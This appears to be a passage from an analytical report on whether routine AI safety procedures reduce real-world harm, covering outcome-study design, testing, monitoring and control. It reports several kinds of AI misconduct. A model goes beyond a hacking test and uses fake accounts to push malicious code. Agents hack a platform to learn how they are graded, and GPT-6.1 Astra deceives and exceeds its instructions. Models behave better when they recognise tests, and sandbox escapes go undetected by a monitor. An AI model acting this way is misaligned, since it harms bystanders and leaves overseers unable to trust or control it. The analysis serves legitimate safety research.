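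Total harm from a chatbot is the sum of $N\times u\times q\times s$ over every type of conversation. Ordinary health questions are probably far more common than requests for weapons, so a small error rate in answering them could hurt more people than all the misuse that refusals prevent. In that case, reducing harmful answers to dangerous requests would have little effect on total harm.

### What an outcome study would need

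Companies often release updates gradually, which offers a way to measure effects on people. If OpenAI chose at random which users received a new safeguard first, researchers could compare them with users who were still waiting. The estimated effect would be

$$(E_{\mathrm{after}}-E_{\mathrm{before}})-(L_{\mathrm{after}}-L_{\mathrm{before}}),$$

where $E$ is the rate of harm among early users and $L$ is the rate among late users. "After" means the period when only the early users have the safeguard. Subtracting the late users' change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a seasonal rise in self-harm.

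Data on harm would have to come from outside the chatbot, for instance from hospital or death records. An independent body could match these records to user accounts without giving the company anyone's medical history. The records would include people who got help from another tool after ChatGPT refused them, so the result would account for displacement. Studies of fraud and violence would need a different design, because the victim may never have used the chatbot. Researchers could introduce the safeguard in some regions before others and compare local crime figures.

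The groups would have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0-\lambda_1)^2}$$

users for a year, where $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the yearly rates of harm without and with the safeguard. If 10 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year and the safeguard prevented 5% of those deaths, each group would need about 61 million people. For hospital visits 20 times as common as suicides, about three million would be enough. ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of this size, but few other chatbots do.

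Researchers would also need access to conversation logs, with strong privacy protection, to check whether the rate of unsafe answers fell as the company claimed. They should publish their definition of harm before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one. Delaying a safeguard that probably saves lives would be hard to justify, but releasing it in a random order adds little risk when the release takes several weeks anyway.

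No published study appears to have combined a comparison of safeguards, random assignment, plans registered in advance and a measure of harm to people. Researchers have used medical records to find patients with psychosis who had harmful interactions with chatbots, but they did not compare safeguards. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its teen version launched, but it measured answers rather than injuries. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned access to AI and registered their plans in advance, but they measured laboratory skill.

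OpenAI plans to publish some relevant data in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures, such as account bans or errors in predicting users' ages. To support a claim about total harm, the report would need to give the number of relevant conversations as well as the unsafe rate. Monthly figures would be much more useful than a six-month total, which would mix the months before and after OpenAI announced the new weapons limits near the end of October.

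## Why routine procedures worked where they did

In several of these cases, routine measures clearly reduced harmful answers, though nobody knows how many injuries safety training has prevented. There are at least seven plausible explanations for why the measures worked. Comparing the cases can show where an explanation fails, which helps in judging whether the same procedures will work on more capable models. But the comparison can't show how much each explanation contributes, because there are only about half a dozen cases and they differ in many ways.

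### Ordinary requests and visible harm

A chatbot's average behaviour matters most if most harmful answers go to people who ask plainly. Grok's image episode supports this explanation, because simple requests were enough to get a sexualised picture, and restricting those requests mostly stopped the pictures on Grok's public account. Yudkowsky's warning about rare inputs that only an adversary would find mattered little here, because hardly anyone needed one.

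Average behaviour is a good guide to harms that accumulate in small amounts, such as harassment and bad advice, but not to harms where one successful user can affect millions of people. The consultant in Mali had a surveillance system that covered millions of SIM cards, but that one account would not noticeably change an average.

Developers can also train against a harm only if a person or a program can recognise it. On OLMo 3, two automatic judges gave very different estimates of how many answers were harmful, but supervised tuning greatly reduced the number by both measures. When someone asks plainly for help with a crime, the harm is usually visible in the text. It was much less visible in the conversations where Claude played fictional people on dating apps, because the deception was in the apps' advertising.

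Judges can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as they don't all err in the same direction. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's October 2025 update often disagreed but still found a clear improvement, because random disagreement largely averages out over hundreds of answers. A preference that judges share does not average out, and one probably contributed to the flattery in GPT-4o.

### Feedback and default protection

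OpenAI noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update within days, which supports the idea that deployment gives quick feedback. But when Allan Brooks reported severe psychological harm, the company's support staff sent him only routine advice. A change that affects millions of people at once is evidently easier for a company to notice than one person's account of a long conversation.

Feedback is also poor at revealing rare failures. If each conversation independently has a probability $p$ of going badly wrong, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% only when $p$ is more than about $3/n$. A reviewer who found no failure of some kind in 1.3 million conversations, the size of Williams and colleagues' sample, could rule out only rates above 2.3 per million. On a service with 100 million daily conversations, that would still allow up to 230 failures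 a day.

Safeguards that apply to every user by default also restrict people who would never choose them, including those who intend harm. X's restrictions worked this way on Grok's public account, but they did not cover the app, which continued to produce sexual images.

The explanation is weaker for models that companies use or test privately. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often run models internally without safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

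According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off, since they want to know what a model can do without them, but the safeguards that protect customers by default then don't protect bystanders.

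### Named dangers and paid attackers

Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the clearest success from work aimed at a specific danger. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily for other subjects than for biology.

Naming a danger seems to help only if somebody builds a test or safeguard for it and the company uses it. OpenAI had named sycophancy as a danger before the GPT-4o update but did not require a test for it. X's terms prohibited sexual images made without consent, and Grok still produced them.

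Attacks by outsiders also helped improve the classifiers by exposing the weakness of checking questions and answers separately. However, OLMo 3 Instruct, which had no reported bounty, became much safer on plainly worded requests, so paying outsiders seems to matter mainly for resisting determined attackers. Even against such attackers, a bounty can miss flaws that other experts find, as happened with one version of Anthropic's system.

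### Stopping a release

Testing a model before release protects people only if a bad result can change what the company does. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the next month. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and that it would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

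OpenAI had made the opposite decision about GPT-4o in April 2025, despite some staff's doubts. The company already had tests that could block a release, so the power to stop one was not enough. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the tests covered the behaviour that turned out to be wrong. A failed test is also harder to dismiss than a feeling that a model's manner is slightly off.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as possible reasons to block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise. It was also under more pressure by 2026. That summer, hundreds of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the public reaction to this and similar incidents as fierce.

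Cancelling the launch may also have hurt OpenAI less than it would have at another time. Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two related models the week before. Customers already had new models, although GPT-6.1 was expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

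OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 is better evidence for testing than for training. The company had presumably given the model its usual safety training, but the model was still too deceptive to release. No one can estimate how much harm the decision prevented, because the public never used the model.

### A parallel from surgery

Medicine has a well-known example of a routine that seemed to work in one setting and not in another. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results from eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist. Staff used it to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. After the hospitals adopted it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

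Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

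One proposed reason is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without properly doing the checks. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published with the study, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. The eight hospitals in the first study had also received more help introducing the checklist. Their staff knew that researchers were studying them, which often makes people work more carefully.

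Chatbot training avoids part of this problem because every copy of a trained model has been through the same training, whereas a surgical team can skip a step on any given day. But the steps that people still perform, such as choosing the tests, reading complaints and acting on bad results, can become empty formalities.

### The case that the methods will keep working

Optimists expect that the kind of feedback that improved ordinary chatbots will also work on more capable systems. In a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety, OpenAI described AI progress as continuous and said developers can therefore make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It also said it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Classifiers may be one such method, since a better model can write more realistic training examples and judge harder cases.

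Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that people should think of AI as a normal technology, are more cautious. They recommend identifying specific risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and building defences against each. They expect extra spending on AI control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. Control means limiting what an agent can do even if it misbehaves, for example by cutting it off from the internet or having another model monitor its actions. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Their optimism therefore depends on companies investing in a wider set of precautions than safety fine-tuning.

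The continuity hypothesis holds that dangerous failures usually appear in a milder form first. Its proponents see the recent incidents as support, because the agents involved were still far from causing serious harm, and bad at hiding what they had done, when their misbehaviour became widely known. If the hypothesis is right, developers can find and fix dangerous failures without a complete theory of why a model is safe.

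Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission weakens the general case for optimism about routine procedures, because a known method doesn't protect people if a company doesn't use it. Rapid improvement in AI's abilities also leaves less time between a mild failure and a serious one.

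### Models that recognise a test

Sceptics reply that feedback from tests is useful only if the tests reflect how a model behaves elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that outsiders can hardly tell from alignment benchmarks whether training made a model safer or just taught it to score well. GPT-4o was a mild example of this problem, since OpenAI used the same kind of user ratings to train and test it.

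The problem is worse if a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate $b_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate $b_R$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, the measured rate is

$$m=a\,b_T+(1-a)\,b_R.$$

With $b_T$ at 7% and $b_R$ at 34%, a model that recognises half its tests would have a measured rate of 20.5%. If a later version recognised nine-tenths of them, the measured rate would fall by more than half, to 9.7%, even though the model behaved no better outside tests.

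In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the added line, in which case its rate outside tests could be higher than 34%.

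AISI has found that models' suspicion of being evaluated is now common, at least in some tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate in Anthropic's publications of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that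 estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

Anthropic and AISI examined the same incident, and both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reported that the two organizations disagreed about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explained the improvement.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

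Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is much weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently elsewhere. By this reasoning, OpenAI had good grounds to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after a bad result, but a good result would have been a less reliable reason to release it.

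### Monitoring as a fallback

If tests become less reliable, companies can still watch what a model does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several reasons this is getting harder. One is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Without doing so, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take up to about six minutes.

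AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that control remains useful.

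Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. A method that improves with use may still fall behind if the models improve faster.

### Limited ability as the main protection

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's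 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on models having limited ability. Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation that they may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

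The METR review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. An earlier review by METR (2026), on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, reached a similar conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence suggested the model could not do such work, but considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate.

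These judgements mean that a good record so far is weak evidence about more capable models, because a model that cannot cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether or not its training worked. They do not show that alignment training failed. Lack of ability does not explain why ordinary chatbots wrote fewer harmful answers after tuning, however, because GPT-3 and the OLMo 3 base model could already write such answers.

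### What would count as evidence against each side

The strongest evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's argument would be serious harm by an AI system that had shown no milder failures first. It would also be evidence against the argument if agents escaped at a company that had properly applied the known control methods. Weaker evidence would be the discovery that agents had sabotaged a company's work for months unnoticed, since the continuity argument relies partly on agents being bad at hiding.

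Cotra's objection would be much weaker if capable models behaved the same whether or not they recognised a test. To test this, researchers could suppress the signs of test awareness inside a model and see whether it misbehaved more often. They could also compare failure rates in tests with those in real use, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT, but this works only for failures common enough to measure.

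As a stricter check, one team could secretly train a model to misbehave in certain situations, and another could look for the flaw with the usual tests. If those tests reliably found such flaws, even in models that are good at recognising tests, sceptics would have less reason to distrust a test that finds nothing wrong. Anthropic already cites experience with adversarially designed training as part of its case, but that did not persuade METR that the case was adequate.

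Yudkowsky would probably want more than a good record on any of these tests, because he asks for an argument about why a system is safe. METR's reviewers seem open to evidence from testing and monitoring. To change their assessment of what keeps the risk low, a company would need to show that a model able to cause a catastrophe undetected was very unlikely to try, or that safeguards would stop it.
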